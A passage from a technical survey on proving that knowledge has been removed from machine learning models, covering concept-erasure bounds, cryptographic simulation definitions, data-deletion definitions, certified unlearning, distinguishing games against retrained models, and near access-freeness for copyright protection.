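| LEOPARD, 50 dimensions | 54.1% | 54.1% | Neural networks, average of five runs |
| Obliviator, no task labels | 56% | 56% | Five-layer network, best of three runs |
| Obliviator, with task labels | 56% | 61% | Five-layer network, best of three runs |
| Autoencoder | 56% | 74% | Five-layer network, best of three runs |

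The autoencoder preserves the most, but Simai and colleagues trained each method with five random seeds and reported the seed with the best trade-off. A developer who releases one model might get a worse one.

### Bounds from a finite sample

None of the three papers uses a finite sample to prove a limit on what a specified family of nonlinear predictors can extract. Akbari and colleagues say that finding a theoretical guarantee for optimal nonlinear erasure is an open problem, and Simai and colleagues say that training may not meet the conditions of their theorem.

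*Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) claims a bound of this kind for image generators. It considers a discriminator, a network trained to detect the concept, and compares its error on n examples with the error of the best discriminator. With probability at least 1 − δ, the two supposedly differ by no more than a constant times

> √((VC + log(1/δ))/n)

The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. From this, the paper concludes that an observed error near 50% implies negligible leakage. But the proof is only a sketch and assumes that the trained discriminator approximates the best one. A VC bound limits the gap between each classifier's error on the sample and its true error, but it doesn't show that training found the best classifier.

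For kernel predictors, a valid bound follows from the earlier limit of 1.44·B·D bits for logistic regression, with B (the maximum length of the weight vector) and D (the average distance from the class means to the overall mean) now measured in feature space. Feature vectors of a Gaussian kernel all have length 1. A standard concentration inequality then says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the mean of n new examples from one class is within

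> (1 + √(2 ln(1/δ)))/√n

of that class's true mean. Suppose an auditor has 5,000 new examples from each of two equally common classes, and the sample means happen to be identical. At 95% confidence, D could still be 0.053, so for B = 10 the bound allows a gain of 0.76 bits out of a possible 1. To bring it down to 0.01 bits, the auditor would need nearly 30 million examples per class. The bound would apply only to predictors that use this kernel and respect the limit on B, which leaves out neural networks in general.

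### What stronger attackers recover

Since there is no useful bound for networks, the evidence for nonlinear erasure is that particular attackers failed, and the results depend on which attackers are used. When Akbari and colleagues tested a single four-layer encoder, their neural networks did no better than guessing, while a support vector machine recovered gender with about 80% accuracy. After they reduced the number of dimensions, the networks did about as well as the support vector machine. The information had been there before the reduction, but the networks had been hard to train.

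After applying an older method, KRaM, to BERT's representations of biographies, Saillenfest and Lemberger could still predict gender with 56.4% accuracy, about three points above guessing. Akbari and colleagues tested earlier methods, including KRaM, with their ten attackers, and even the best method left accuracy about eight points above guessing. Each team trained its own version of KRaM, so the attackers may not explain the whole difference.

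An attacker who knows the edit can do even better. Simai and colleagues tested an edit that matches the means and covariances of toxic and harmless prompts in the activations of a Qwen model. New probes detected toxicity 71.3% of the time from the edited activations. But the edit is invertible, and after the researchers undid it, the probes reached 84.9%, close to the 86.8% for unedited activations.

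Their own autoencoder also looks weaker under other attacks. On one set of tweets, where guessing is right 50.1% of the time, a four-layer network predicted race with 52.9% accuracy, and a classifier that looks up the nearest training examples reached 57.3%.

They also tested independence on new data by comparing HSIC with its values after randomly shuffling the labels. They drew 20 separate samples from each set of tweets. With 1,000 tweets per sample, the test never rejected independence. With 5,000, it rejected independence in 13 of 20 samples from one set and 10 of 20 from the other, whereas it would reject independent data about one time in 20. The codes therefore still depend on race, but samples of 1,000 tweets were too small to show it.

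## The simulation definition: nothing beyond a reference model

Guardedness only covers predictors that guess a label from a model's activations. We need a broader definition for extractors who can also query the model, retrain it or write a program around it. Cryptographers developed one for encryption in the 1980s by comparing what someone can compute when given an object to what they could compute without it.

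### From ciphertexts to proofs

A good encryption scheme should reveal nothing about the message, but an eavesdropper may already know something about it, such as that it is in English. Goldwasser and Micali, in *Probabilistic Encryption*, therefore require only that whatever someone can efficiently compute about the message from the ciphertext, they can also efficiently compute without the ciphertext. This condition became known as *semantic security*. Lindell (2017), in *How To Simulate It*, requires that for every efficient attack algorithm A that receives the ciphertext, there is an efficient algorithm A′ that doesn't receive it but guesses any property of the message correctly almost as often as A does. Both algorithms receive the message's length and the same auxiliary information.

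The proof builds A′ from A. A′ generates its own key, encrypts a string of zeros as long as the message, gives the result to A, and outputs whatever A outputs. If A did noticeably worse on the encrypted zeros than on the real ciphertext, its success rate could be used to tell the two apart, which a good scheme rules out. A′ therefore does about as well as A. Cryptographers call A′ a *simulator* because it runs A on an imitation of the real situation.

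Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, apply the idea to conversations in which a prover convinces a verifier that a statement is true. Such a proof is *zero-knowledge* if the verifier could have generated everything it sees in polynomial time without the prover, with the same or almost the same probabilities.

In one standard example, the prover claims to have a square root w of a number y modulo N, where N is a large number with secret factors. The prover picks a random r and sends r². The verifier then asks for either r or rw and checks the answer by squaring it. A prover without the root can prepare for only one of the two questions, so it passes twenty rounds with probability about one in a million.

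A simulator without the root guesses which question will come, prepares for it, and restarts the round if the guess was wrong. It needs two attempts on average to produce a record that looks exactly like a real one, so the verifier gets nothing from real conversations that it couldn't have produced alone.

The definition also has to cover verifiers who break the rules. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a protocol in which the prover shows that y has no square root modulo x. The verifier sends numbers, each either a random square or a random square times y, and the prover identifies the squares. An honest verifier already knows the answers because it made the numbers. But a dishonest one can send 42 and learn whether it is a square modulo x, which nobody knew how to compute efficiently. An auditor who tests a language model only with ordinary prompts could miss a leak of this kind.

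### When a machine counts as knowing something

*Proofs of knowledge* address the opposite problem, showing that a prover has some information. Under their definition, a machine knows a secret if an efficient extractor can obtain the secret by running the machine.

In the square-root protocol, the extractor lets the prover send r² and asks for r. It then resets the prover to the moment after it sent r², asks for rw, and divides the second answer by the first. This gives the root w, however the prover stores it. For example, let N = 77, y = 23 and w = 10. If r = 5, the prover sends 25 and answers 5 to the first question and 50 to the second, and 50/5 = 10.

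A single successful extractor proves knowledge, but a proof of absence has to cover every extractor in the class. The type of access also matters. In the square-root protocol, the prover reveals its secret to someone who can reset it, but reveals nothing to a verifier who sees each round once. Anyone with a language model's weights can restore any earlier state and repeat the same random choices, while users of a chat service can usually resend a conversation but not fix the random choices.

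### The version for models

Let M be the model under test and R the reference model. M contains nothing beyond R, up to a tolerance ε, if:

> for every efficient extractor A there is an efficient simulator A′ such that, for every efficient test D,
>
> |Pr[D(A(M)) = yes] − Pr[D(A′(R)) = yes]| ≤ ε

The probabilities are over the randomness in training and in the choices of A, A′ and D. The definition means that whatever someone can obtain from M, someone could have obtained from R, up to differences that no efficient test can detect.

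This requires more than the absence of the target knowledge. If the training data of M include last week's newspaper and those of R don't, an extractor can output a headline that no simulator can reproduce. M then fails the definition even if it lacks all hazardous knowledge. A developer who cares only about a target Y can require the weaker condition

> Pr[A(M) = Y] ≤ Pr[A′(R) = Y] + ε

which is the template from the first section, with the simulator's success as the baseline.

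A′ may depend on A, but both must be fixed before the target is drawn at random. Otherwise A′ could contain the answer, or even a full copy of M's weights, and every model would pass. Semantic security orders its quantifiers the same way. In Lindell's statement, one A′ must work for every distribution of messages and every property that A might try to guess.

The tolerance also has to be the same for every target. Lindell points out that zero knowledge would be trivial if each statement could have its own negligible error. The simulator could fail while the security parameter was small, then find the secret by exhaustive search once the parameter was large enough to give it time. A developer who chose a separate ε for each fact after testing could similarly excuse any leak.

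With white-box access, requiring one simulation method that works for all extractors does not make the definition stronger. One possible extractor outputs the weights of M, so the definition already requires an efficient procedure g that turns R into something indistinguishable from M. Running A on g(R) then simulates any other extractor A. The white-box definition is therefore met exactly when someone who has R could efficiently produce something indistinguishable from M.

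### Access and computing time

The simulator should normally have the same kind of access to R as the extractor has to M. If the extractor can only query M but the simulator can read R's weights, the guarantee allows a few queries to M to reveal as much as R's weights. For the same reason, a white-box guarantee doesn't automatically imply a black-box one. The white-box guarantee covers extractors that only query M, but the corresponding simulator might need R's weights.

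The simulator's computing time matters just as much. Goldwasser and colleagues want the prover to reveal nothing that would help the verifier compute anything much faster than before. A definition that allows the simulator unlimited time can't enforce this. Suppose M stores the result of a long search that R could in principle carry out. An extractor can read the result from M in a second while the simulator takes a century to compute it with R, and the definition is still satisfied. Any knowledge that can be deduced therefore counts as absent, so an unlimited simulator makes absence too easy to achieve, whereas unlimited extractors made it almost impossible.

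A simulator limited to polynomial time may still take, for instance, the square of the extractor's time. If the extractor runs for one second on a machine that performs 10¹² steps per second, the simulator may take 10²⁴ steps, or about 32,000 years on the same machine. A useful claim about hazardous knowledge therefore needs a limit on how many times slower the simulator may be. In the encryption proof, the simulator needs only the extra time to generate a key and encrypt some zeros.

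### Why indistinguishability is sufficient but not necessary

The simulation definition holds if no efficient test distinguishes M from R with an advantage above ε. The simulator runs the extractor A on R. As with the success rates in the first section, if a test D distinguished A(M) from A(R) with an advantage above ε, running A and then D would distinguish M from R with the same advantage, contradicting the assumption. If the assumption covers only tests that run for at most T steps, the conclusion covers only extractors and tests whose combined running time is at most T steps.

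The converse fails, because a model can contain nothing beyond R and still be distinguishable from R. Suppose M is a copy of R, except that the developer has written "version 2" into unused space in the weights. A test that looks for the label tells the two models apart every time. But a simulator can add the label to R and run the extractor on the result, which reproduces the extractor's output on M exactly, so M contains nothing beyond R. The same argument works for any change to R that somebody could make efficiently without the target knowledge, such as compressing the weights.

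An unlearning method may leave marks of this sort. An auditor who can tell an unlearned model from a retrained one has shown that unlearning did not reproduce retraining, but not that the unlearned model still contains the target knowledge.

The mark can even be an encrypted copy of the target. If the scheme is semantically secure and nobody has the decryption key, the simulator can write an encryption of zeros into R instead, and no efficient test can distinguish the two. The protocol is therefore absent under the simulation definition, although it was present under the mutual information definition. The encryption must be randomised. If the scheme always encrypts the same message to the same ciphertext under a published key, an extractor can find out whether the weights hide "1948" or "1949" by encrypting both years and checking which ciphertext matches.

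For encryption, semantic security is equivalent to indistinguishability because the comparison is between two messages encrypted by the same scheme, so any label the scheme adds appears on both. A developer can make a similar comparison for models by training one on a corpus that gives the founding year as 1948 and another on a corpus that gives it as 1949, then applying the same unlearning method to both. If the two years are equally likely and no efficient test can distinguish the resulting models with an advantage above ε, no efficient extractor can identify the right year with a probability above ½ + ε/2. Harmless marks that appear on both models don't affect this comparison, and it needs no reference model, but it covers only the fact that the developer varied.

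### Three definitions of data deletion

Three papers give definitions of this type for cases where people ask a company to delete their data. *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* (Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan, 2020) compares two runs of a system. In the real run, a user sends data to the company and later asks the company to delete it, while everybody else (the "environment") also interacts with the company. In the ideal run, the user sends nothing. Deletion succeeds if no test, given the company's final memory and everything the environment saw, can tell the two runs apart with more than a negligible advantage. The paper gives computational, statistical and perfect versions of the definition, and the perfect version allows no advantage.

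This definition covers traces that a simple erasure would miss. For example, if a server stores files one after another, a gap may reveal the size of a deleted file and perhaps its owner. The definition assumes the company is honest, since a dishonest one could keep a secret copy. It also prohibits the company from showing the user's data to anyone else, even before the deletion request, because those people would then have seen something that doesn't exist in the ideal run. A weaker version allows sharing with others who also delete the data.

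Cohen, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten*, object that no public bulletin board could satisfy this. Under their alternative, *deletion-as-control*, the company may use the data freely until the request. Afterwards, its memory must have a plausible explanation that doesn't involve the user. The ideal run replays only the messages that other people sent in the real run, and a simulator chooses the random numbers that the company's program uses. The definition has two conditions:

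- the chosen numbers are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable from genuinely random ones, in the sense used for certified unlearning;
- with probability at least 1 − δ, the ideal run ends with exactly the same memory as the real one.

If Bob copied Alice's post to the board before she deleted it, his copy may stay, because his message is part of the replay.

One simulator has to work for every user and every environment, but it may take unlimited time, since it only has to show that the program's memory could have arisen without the user's messages. Suppose a program starts with a random string, XORs every message into it, and ignores deletion requests. The simulator XORs Alice's messages into the starting string. The result is as random as the original, and combining it with the other users' messages gives exactly the same memory, so the program complies perfectly even though it deletes nothing.

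Cohen and colleagues also found a loophole in the 2020 model that let the company reread its random numbers without counting them as part of its memory. The company could therefore encrypt everything with a key made from those numbers and never delete anything. In their own model, the program can read each random bit only once unless it stores the bit in memory.

Godin and Lamontagne (2022), in *Deletion-Compliance in the Absence of Privacy*, follow zero knowledge more directly. Their simulator receives everything the environment saw and must produce something indistinguishable from the company's memory. They suggest that the company could publish the simulator's code so that an auditor could run it and compare its output with that memory. Cohen and colleagues consider this definition too permissive because it lets the company keep whatever it has shown to someone else. A developer that published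 its model's weights would pass automatically, since the environment would have seen them.

The table gives the assessment of Cohen and colleagues for four services:

| Service | Garg and colleagues | Godin and Lamontagne | Cohen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private file storage | Can comply | Can comply | Can comply |
| Public bulletin board | Cannot comply | Can comply without deleting anything | Can comply |
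| Model trained once, then published | Can comply | Can comply without deleting anything | Can comply |
| Public directory with usage statistics | Cannot comply | Can comply without deleting anything | Can comply |

Godin and Lamontagne analyse a bulletin board that does have to delete posts, because it keeps no record of who has read them.

### What differential privacy proves, and for whom

A published model can comply with both Garg's and Cohen's definitions if the developer trains it with *differential privacy*. This method adds noise so that the distribution of trained models is (ε, δ)-indistinguishable with and without any one person's data. The developer discards the dataset after training and can then ignore deletion requests.

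Differential privacy also gives a proof of the simulation definition. Let R be a model trained in the same way without one person's data. For any extractor A and any set of outputs T,

> Pr[A(M) is in T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(R) is in T] + δ

so a simulator can simply run A on R. The argument applies to any model trained this way, including a language model, but only to knowledge that comes from a single person or document, whichever unit the developer chose to protect.

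The bound weakens quickly when several documents contain the same knowledge. Suppose ε = 1 for each document and an extractor using R has a one-in-a-million chance of guessing a secret. Ignoring δ, its chance using M is at most 2.7 in a million if one document contained the secret, and about 2% if ten did. With fourteen documents, the limit exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. Cohen and colleagues note that a differentially private model may still perform very well even if everyone in the training data asks for deletion. If knowledge is spread over many sources, as hazardous chemistry is, the developer could honour every request and still have a model that contains all of that knowledge.

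A developer can also satisfy the simulation definition by retraining from scratch and releasing the result, which makes M and R the same kind of model. The definition is harder to satisfy when a developer instead alters a large language model after training. Garg et al. and Cohen et al. prove their results for data structures and certain learning algorithms, and Brimhall et al. test unlearning on image classifiers. None of these papers proves that a language model altered after training satisfies the definition.

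### Which model to compare with

All these guarantees bound only the difference between M and R. If an extractor can plan a dangerous synthesis in 70% of attempts with either model, the definition holds with ε = 0 even though M is unsafe. A safety claim therefore also needs an upper limit on success with R. That limit is itself a claim that R lacks the target, and it needs evidence independent of the comparison.

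If the target is a random secret, such as a ten-digit code picked at random after R's training ended, no extractor without other information can guess it from R with a probability above one in ten billion. This bound may not hold for a synthesis route, because R may be able to derive the route from information it does contain.

*A model retrained on filtered data* is the natural reference when a developer wants to know what particular documents contributed. It shares M's size and training method, so most of the difference between the two models comes from the filter. But it keeps everything the remaining documents imply and anything hazardous the filter missed.

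*An older model* can't contain facts that didn't exist when its training ended, though it may have predicted some of them. Its weakness as a reference is that it differs from M in many other ways. Suppose an extractor answers 30% of a set of hazardous questions with an older model, 45% with one retrained on filtered data, and 46% with M. M adds one point over the retrained model, so the filtered documents contribute almost nothing. It adds 16 points over the older model, perhaps because M is better at reasoning. The 16-point gain matters more to someone deciding whether to release M to people who currently have only the older model.

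*A smaller model* stores less, but if it was trained on the same corpus, it may store the target too. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, a model with a million parameters has room for about 450 kilobytes, far more than a short protocol needs. The simulator's computing budget is especially important here. If a small model solves a task in 1% of independent attempts, a simulator that makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If correct answers are easy to recognise, that simulator does as well as an extractor who solves the task 63% of the time with a single attempt on M. The definition then holds, even though M reduces the number of attempts from 100 to one.

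The strictest choice is to use no reference model, as in semantic security, where the simulator receives no ciphertext. The baseline is what people can do with their own knowledge and computers. For a hazardous capability, a comparison with this baseline is close to what a safety regulator would want to know, but every general skill that helps with the task counts against M. A developer could remove every hazardous document and still fail to meet the definition, because the model can explain a textbook or debug a program.

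## Indistinguishability from a model retrained without the data

If the reference is a model retrained without the data, a developer can meet the simulation definition by making the unlearned model indistinguishable from it. Certified removal limits what anyone can infer from the unlearned model alone. Brimhall and colleagues propose a game that also gives the adversary the model from before unlearning, which makes the game much harder for a developer to pass.

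### Certified removal

Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, were among the first to apply the (ε, δ) condition described earlier to unlearning, under the name certified removal. With A as the training procedure and U as the unlearning procedure, it requires that, for every dataset D, record x in D and set T of models,

> Pr[U(A(D), D, x) is in T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D without x) is in T] + δ

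and the same holds with the two probabilities exchanged.

An unlearned model can have weights close to those of the retrained model and still be distinguishable from it. Suppose a linear regression has one weight per record, which is zero unless that record was in the training data. If unlearning shrinks a deleted record's weight to 0.001, anyone who reads that weight can tell that the record was in the training data.

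For linear classifiers, Guo and colleagues take one Newton step, which uses the slope and curvature of the loss to estimate the best weights without x. The estimate is slightly off, and the direction of the error can reveal something about x. To mask the direction of the error, the developer adds a random linear term to the loss before training. The bound on the error grows in proportion to the number of deletions, so noise that gives ε = 0.01 after one deletion gives ε = 1 after a hundred.

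The proof needs a convex loss, which neural networks don't have. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks*, limit the length of the weight vector to C, take a modified Newton step, and then add Gaussian noise to every weight, with standard deviation

> σ ≥ (Δ/ε) · √(2 ln(1.25/δ))

Δ is an upper bound on the distance between the weights after the step and the best weights for the remaining data. Their basic theorem gives

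> Δ = 2C(MC + λ)/(λ + λ_min)

where M limits how fast the curvature changes, λ is a constant that stabilises the step, and λ_min is the smallest curvature, which is negative for a non-convex loss. Δ is then larger than 2C, the greatest distance between any two permitted weight vectors. A developer who skipped the Newton step and only added noise could prove a slightly better guarantee. For ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, each single weight would need noise of more than 19 times C, which would destroy the network.

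Basaran and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming a strongly convex loss. The survey *SoK* (2026) still describes non-convex losses as a barrier to certifying large deep models.

Zhang's and Basaran's definitions also change the reference model. They compare the unlearned model with a retrained model that has gone through the unlearning procedure with nothing to forget, so both have received the same noise. Without this change the guarantee could fail completely. If training always finds the same best weights, a retrained model has exactly those weights with probability 1, while an unlearned model with added Gaussian noise has them with probability 0.

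### The game, move by move

The game of Brimhall and colleagues has two players, a challenger in the role of the developer and an adversary.

1. The challenger announces the training and unlearning algorithms.
2. The adversary chooses a dataset.
3. The challenger trains the original model on it and gives that model to the adversary.
4. The adversary chooses the forget set.
5. The challenger applies unlearning to the original model. It also trains a control model, from a fresh random start, on the remaining data.
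6. The challenger flips a coin to decide the order and hands over both models. In the white-box game the adversary receives their weights, and in the black-box game it can only query them.
7. The adversary says which model is the unlearned one.

Unlearning succeeds if no efficient adversary can distinguish the unlearned model from one retrained without the data more than negligibly better than by guessing. The adversary has the original model itself, even in the black-box game. Retraining from scratch always meets this definition, so a useful method must also take less computation than retraining.

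Brimhall and colleagues played the game with ResNet-18, an image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten equal classes. They tested Zhang's method and three heuristic methods. "Bad teacher" trains the model to imitate a randomly initialised network on the forget set. "Amnesiac" unlearning tries to reverse the updates that the forget set caused. Selective synaptic dampening (SSD) shrinks the weights that matter most to the forget set.

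Their adversary used two scores. The first came from a membership inference attack, which guesses whether an image was in the training data. The heuristic methods usually pushed this score below the control model's, which let the adversary identify the unlearned model. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, had warned of this "Streisand effect", in which an attempt to forget a sample makes it more noticeable. The second score measured how far a candidate's predictions on noisy copies of the forgotten images diverged from the original model's. The unlearned model usually stayed closer to the original than the control did.

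Over 128 trials with random forget sets, the adversary won more than 60% of the time at every set size, and more often as the sets grew. When the forget set was a whole class, the adversary won every time with either score.

The divergence score distinguished models unlearned with Zhang's method from the control 100% of the time with 1,000 images to forget, at each of five noise levels from 0.00001 to 0.1. More noise moved the unlearned model further from the original, so Brimhall and colleagues expect the unlearned model's score to nearly match the control's at some noise level between 0.001 and 0.01, but they tested no levels between those two.

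But the control model received no noise, so this experiment does not test the comparison in Zhang's certificate. At high noise levels, the adversary may simply have recognised the noise. A fair test would add the same noise to the control.

### What the original model gives away

Certified removal and the game can give different results even when the certificate is perfect. Suppose a model is a single number, the average of its training data plus random noise that the developer draws during training. The data are 10, 20 and 60 and the noise is 2, so the original model is 32. To delete the 60, the developer replaces the old average of 30 with the new average of 15 and keeps the noise, which gives 17. If the developer instead retrains without the 60, the average is also 15 but the noise is drawn again. If the new noise is −1, the retrained model is 14.

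Over many runs, both procedures produce the same distribution, so this method achieves certified removal with ε = 0 and δ = 0. But an adversary who has the data and the original model can work out that the noise was 2, so the unlearned model must be 17. Guo and colleagues' method has the same weakness for least-squares regression with noise in the training loss, because the Newton step is then exact and reuses the old noise.

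Once the data are fixed, the control model is independent of the original model. To pass the game, the unlearned model must also look independent of the original, but unlearning saves work by reusing the original.

The connection between the original and unlearned models can also leak data. Someone who knows the 10 and the 20 and has only the original model would estimate the third value as 3 × 32 − 30 = 66. If they also have the unlearned model, they can work out the noise and find that the value was exactly 60. The retrained model would not have helped, because its noise is unrelated to the original model's. Brimhall and colleagues cite earlier work that recovered forgotten data from the differences between an original and an unlearned model.

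The risk from comparing a model before and after deletion depends on who has the original. If a developer publishes a model's weights and later honours a deletion request, everyone who downloaded the first version still has it. The comparison is then a real threat to private data, but it adds little for an attacker seeking hazardous knowledge, because the first version already contains that knowledge.

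If the developer unlearns before the first release, outsiders never see the original model, but a thief might find something like it on the developer's servers. *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning* (2026) distinguishes "partial" unlearning, which lets the system keep an unpublished model as the starting point for the next deletion, from "perfect" unlearning, which does not. The developer adds noise only to the published copy, so a thief who takes the unpublished one gets a model without the noise that the certificate depends on.

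### Testing the impossibility theorems

Brimhall and colleagues prove that no deterministic unlearning method can pass the game if training is random. The adversary runs the unlearning algorithm on the original model and checks which candidate matches the result. This test fails only if the retrained model happens to be identical to the unlearned one.

Suppose training produces one of two models with equal probability, which meets the theorem's requirement of one bit of entropy. The two candidates are then identical at most half the time. The adversary wins whenever they differ and half the time when they don't, so it wins at least 75% of games. The published proof counts only the cases where they differ, which gives 50% here and no contradiction. Adding the correct guesses from the cases where they are identical fixes the proof. Two training runs of a neural network almost never give the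 same weights, so the adversary almost always wins.

In the black-box game, the adversary can't compare weights, so it needs a query on which the candidate models' outputs differ. If the models output exact probabilities, almost any image works.

The theorem applies to methods that draw noise only during the original training, such as Guo's, but not to those that draw fresh noise during unlearning. *Rewind-to-Delete* (2024) observes that the certified algorithms it compares all add noise, either to the loss, to the final weights or at each training step. Brimhall and colleagues list Zhang's method as deterministic, although it adds noise to the final weights and their own experiment varies the amount.

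Fresh noise isn't enough either, since the bad-teacher method is random and still lost. If training is deterministic, the adversary can retrain the control, so unlearning must reproduce it exactly. A nearest-neighbour classifier does this because it stores its training examples and compares new inputs with them, so deleting an example leaves the same model as never having stored it.

Brimhall and colleagues also consider a developer who uses differential privacy, adding noise to the model's answers and leaving the model unchanged when someone asks for deletion. They prove that this passes the black-box game if both privacy parameters are negligible, but the model is then useless. The adversary may choose the whole dataset as the forget set, so the trained model has to be indistinguishable from one that never trained on anything.

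For example, suppose ε is 2^−40 for each record and δ is zero. Removing a million records one after another can multiply or divide the probability of any answer by at most e^(1,000,000 × 2^−40). This is a change of less than one part in a million, so the answers can hardly depend on the data.

The collapse comes from requiring a negligible advantage. With ε = 0.1 per record, the same calculation gives a factor of e^100,000, a bound too loose to stop the model from learning. But a fixed ε allows the adversary a fixed advantage, and the developer has to decide whether that is acceptable. Brimhall and colleagues suggest a bounded advantage as one possible relaxation. They reject a cap on the number of queries, because the developer would have to retrain the model once it reached the cap. They also say that their theorem doesn't rule out a useful model if the developer adds noise during training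 instead of to the answers.

### Adversaries without the original model

*Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation* (Tu, Hu and Ma, 2024) defines a game in which the adversary sees neither the original model nor the control. The challenger splits the data into a retain set, a forget set and an unused test set of the same size as the forget set. It trains a model on the retain and forget sets, then unlearns the forget set. The adversary receives the unlearned model and samples drawn from either the forget set or the test set, and must guess which set they came from. Its advantage is the difference between how often it answers "test" in the two cases, averaged over all splits.

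Averaging over splits corrects for a bias in ordinary membership tests. An attack that labels every blurry image "forgotten" would appear to succeed even against a retrained model if the forget set contained more blurry images than the test set. When each image appears equally often in both sets, these errors cancel, and no adversary has any advantage against retraining. Testing every split is impractical, so Tu and colleagues use one split and then swap its forget and test sets, which still keeps the adversary's advantage against retraining at exactly zero.

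They also prove that, for a method with (ε, δ)-certified removal,

> advantage ≤ 2 · (1 − (2 − 2δ)/(e^ε + 1))

For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, the adversary's advantage is at most 0.10. This limit reaches 1 at ε = ln 3 (about 1.1), and above that it no longer restricts the advantage. The experiments with privately trained models used ε from 50 to 600, so they could not test the bound, although the advantage did increase with ε.

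On CIFAR-10 without private training, the best attack had an advantage of 0.007 against retraining and 0.11 against SSD, the best of the cheaper methods. Against a model with no unlearning, it reached only 0.41, even though that model had trained on every image in the forget set. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that current attacks are too weak, so a low advantage may make a method look better than it is. The adversary with the original model recognised SSD every time when SSD had to forget a whole class, though the two studies used different forget sets.

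*Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) uses a similarly limited adversary, which sees one model's outputs for a sample and must decide whether the model unlearned that sample or never trained on it.

### From readout functions to target knowledge

None of these adversaries has to extract anything in particular. Golatkar and colleagues connect indistinguishability to the target through *readout functions*, which compute something from the weights, such as a membership guess or an attribute of the forgotten data. For a readout function f, an unlearned model U and a reference R that does not depend on the forget set, they show that

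> KL(f(U) ‖ f(R)) ≤ KL(U ‖ R)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions. A bound on the weights therefore covers every readout function, including those nobody has thought of. If the forget set is random and Y is an attribute of it, the average of the left-hand side also limits the mutual information between Y and f(U). The limit concerns only what the model adds to the retained data. As Golatkar and colleagues point out, anyone can guess that a deleted photograph of a face shows two eyes.

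Adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the weights of both models makes the bound computable. If, for each random seed, the two weight vectors are within a distance d of each other before the noise is added, the divergence is at most d²/(2σ²). For d = 0.01 and σ = 0.1, the bound is 0.005 nats, or about 0.007 bits.

The bound doesn't cover a function that also reads the original weights. In the example with the numbers 10, 20 and 60, the divergence between the unlearned and retrained models is zero, yet someone with both the original and unlearned models can recover the 60.

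*The Unseen Threat* applies readout functions to slightly altered inputs. For a forgotten image x with label y, it defines *residual knowledge* as

> Pr[unlearned model labels x′ as y] / Pr[retrained model labels x′ as y]

where x′ is a random alteration of x within a distance τ. A ratio above 1 means that the unlearned model recognises altered copies more often than the retrained one. On CIFAR-10, after unlearning half of one class, more than 7% of the forgotten images had residual knowledge at a distance of about 0.03. Plain fine-tuning on the remaining data left the ratio about as high as in the original model, while SSD pushed it below 1 even for unaltered images.

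The paper's remedy, RURK, fine-tunes the model to misclassify altered copies of the forgotten images. RURK kept the ratio near 1 for small alterations and lowered it for larger ones. But an adversary could distinguish the resulting model from the retrained one either by its error rate on the forgotten images (14.6%, compared with 9.5%) or by the number of passes through the data it needed to relearn them (more than 30, compared with about 17).

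The 7% figure also needs a baseline. *The Unseen Threat* sets the retrained model's ratio to exactly 1, which is the result of comparing a model with itself. A second model, retrained from a different random start, would disagree with the first on some altered images even though neither had seen the forgotten ones. The paper's theory has the same gap, because it treats models with the same distribution as identical. The paper's proof that disagreement is inevitable assumes that the two models agree on at most half of all possible inputs. But on ordinary test images, two models that are each right about 93% of the time must agree on at least about 86%.

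### When the game measures the wrong thing

Suppose the adversary chooses an empty forget set. The developer correctly returns the original model unchanged, while the control is trained from new random weights. The adversary recognises the original and wins, although there was nothing to forget. Under certified removal, ε = 0 in this case, as it should be. The divergence score in the CIFAR-10 experiments may also have worked partly by detecting a shared starting point.

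Being able to tell the unlearned model from the control is evidence about the target only if the test works by extracting the target, as the earlier example of the harmless "version 2" label showed. If an adversary extracts a deleted phone number in 40% of attempts on the unlearned model and 1% of attempts on the control, the number is easier to extract from the unlearned model than from the control. The stronger definition is still useful because a developer who meets it doesn't need to predict which differences might matter.

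If the adversary loses, both models may still contain the target, because retraining without the data does not guarantee that the knowledge is gone. Brimhall and colleagues propose a version of the game for fine-tuning, in which both models start from the same large pretrained model. If pretraining supplied the hazardous knowledge, a developer could pass this version perfectly by unlearning the fine-tuning data, while both models kept all of that knowledge.

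## Near access-freeness: bounding each output against a safe model

Someone who can only query a model sees only its answers, so a developer can compare those answers with those of a model that never had the material. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) gives the most developed guarantee of this kind, intended to stop text and image generators from copying works in their training data. To prove copying under US law, a plaintiff must show that the defendant had access to the work and produced something substantially similar, so the definition uses a model without access to the work as its baseline.

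### A safe model for each work

A *safe function* assigns to each protected work C a model, safe_C, that trained without access to C. It can be one of the reference models discussed earlier, or a model trained on a small collection that people have checked carefully. A model p is *k-near access-free* if, for every prompt x and every work C,

> Δ(p(·|x) ‖ safe_C(·|x)) ≤ k

where Δ measures how far the first distribution departs from the second. The strictest choice is the *maximum divergence*, the largest value of log₂(p(y|x)/safe_C(y|x)) over all outputs y that p can produce. No output is then more than 2^k times as likely from p as from the safe model. An output may become less likely by any factor, whereas differential privacy limits changes in both directions.

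A bound on sets of outputs follows in one step. For each output, p(y|x) ≤ 2^k · safe_C(y|x). Adding this up over all outputs in a set E gives

> p(E|x) ≤ 2^k · safe_C(E|x)

For copyright, E contains everything substantially similar to C. Suppose the safe model produces such a text with probability 2^−40. If k = 20, the model under test produces one with probability at most 2^−20, or about one in a million. If k = 40, the limit is 1, which does not restrict the model at all. Even at k = 20, the limits for a million prompts add up to 0.95, so the guarantee no longer makes it unlikely that at least one answer contains such a text.

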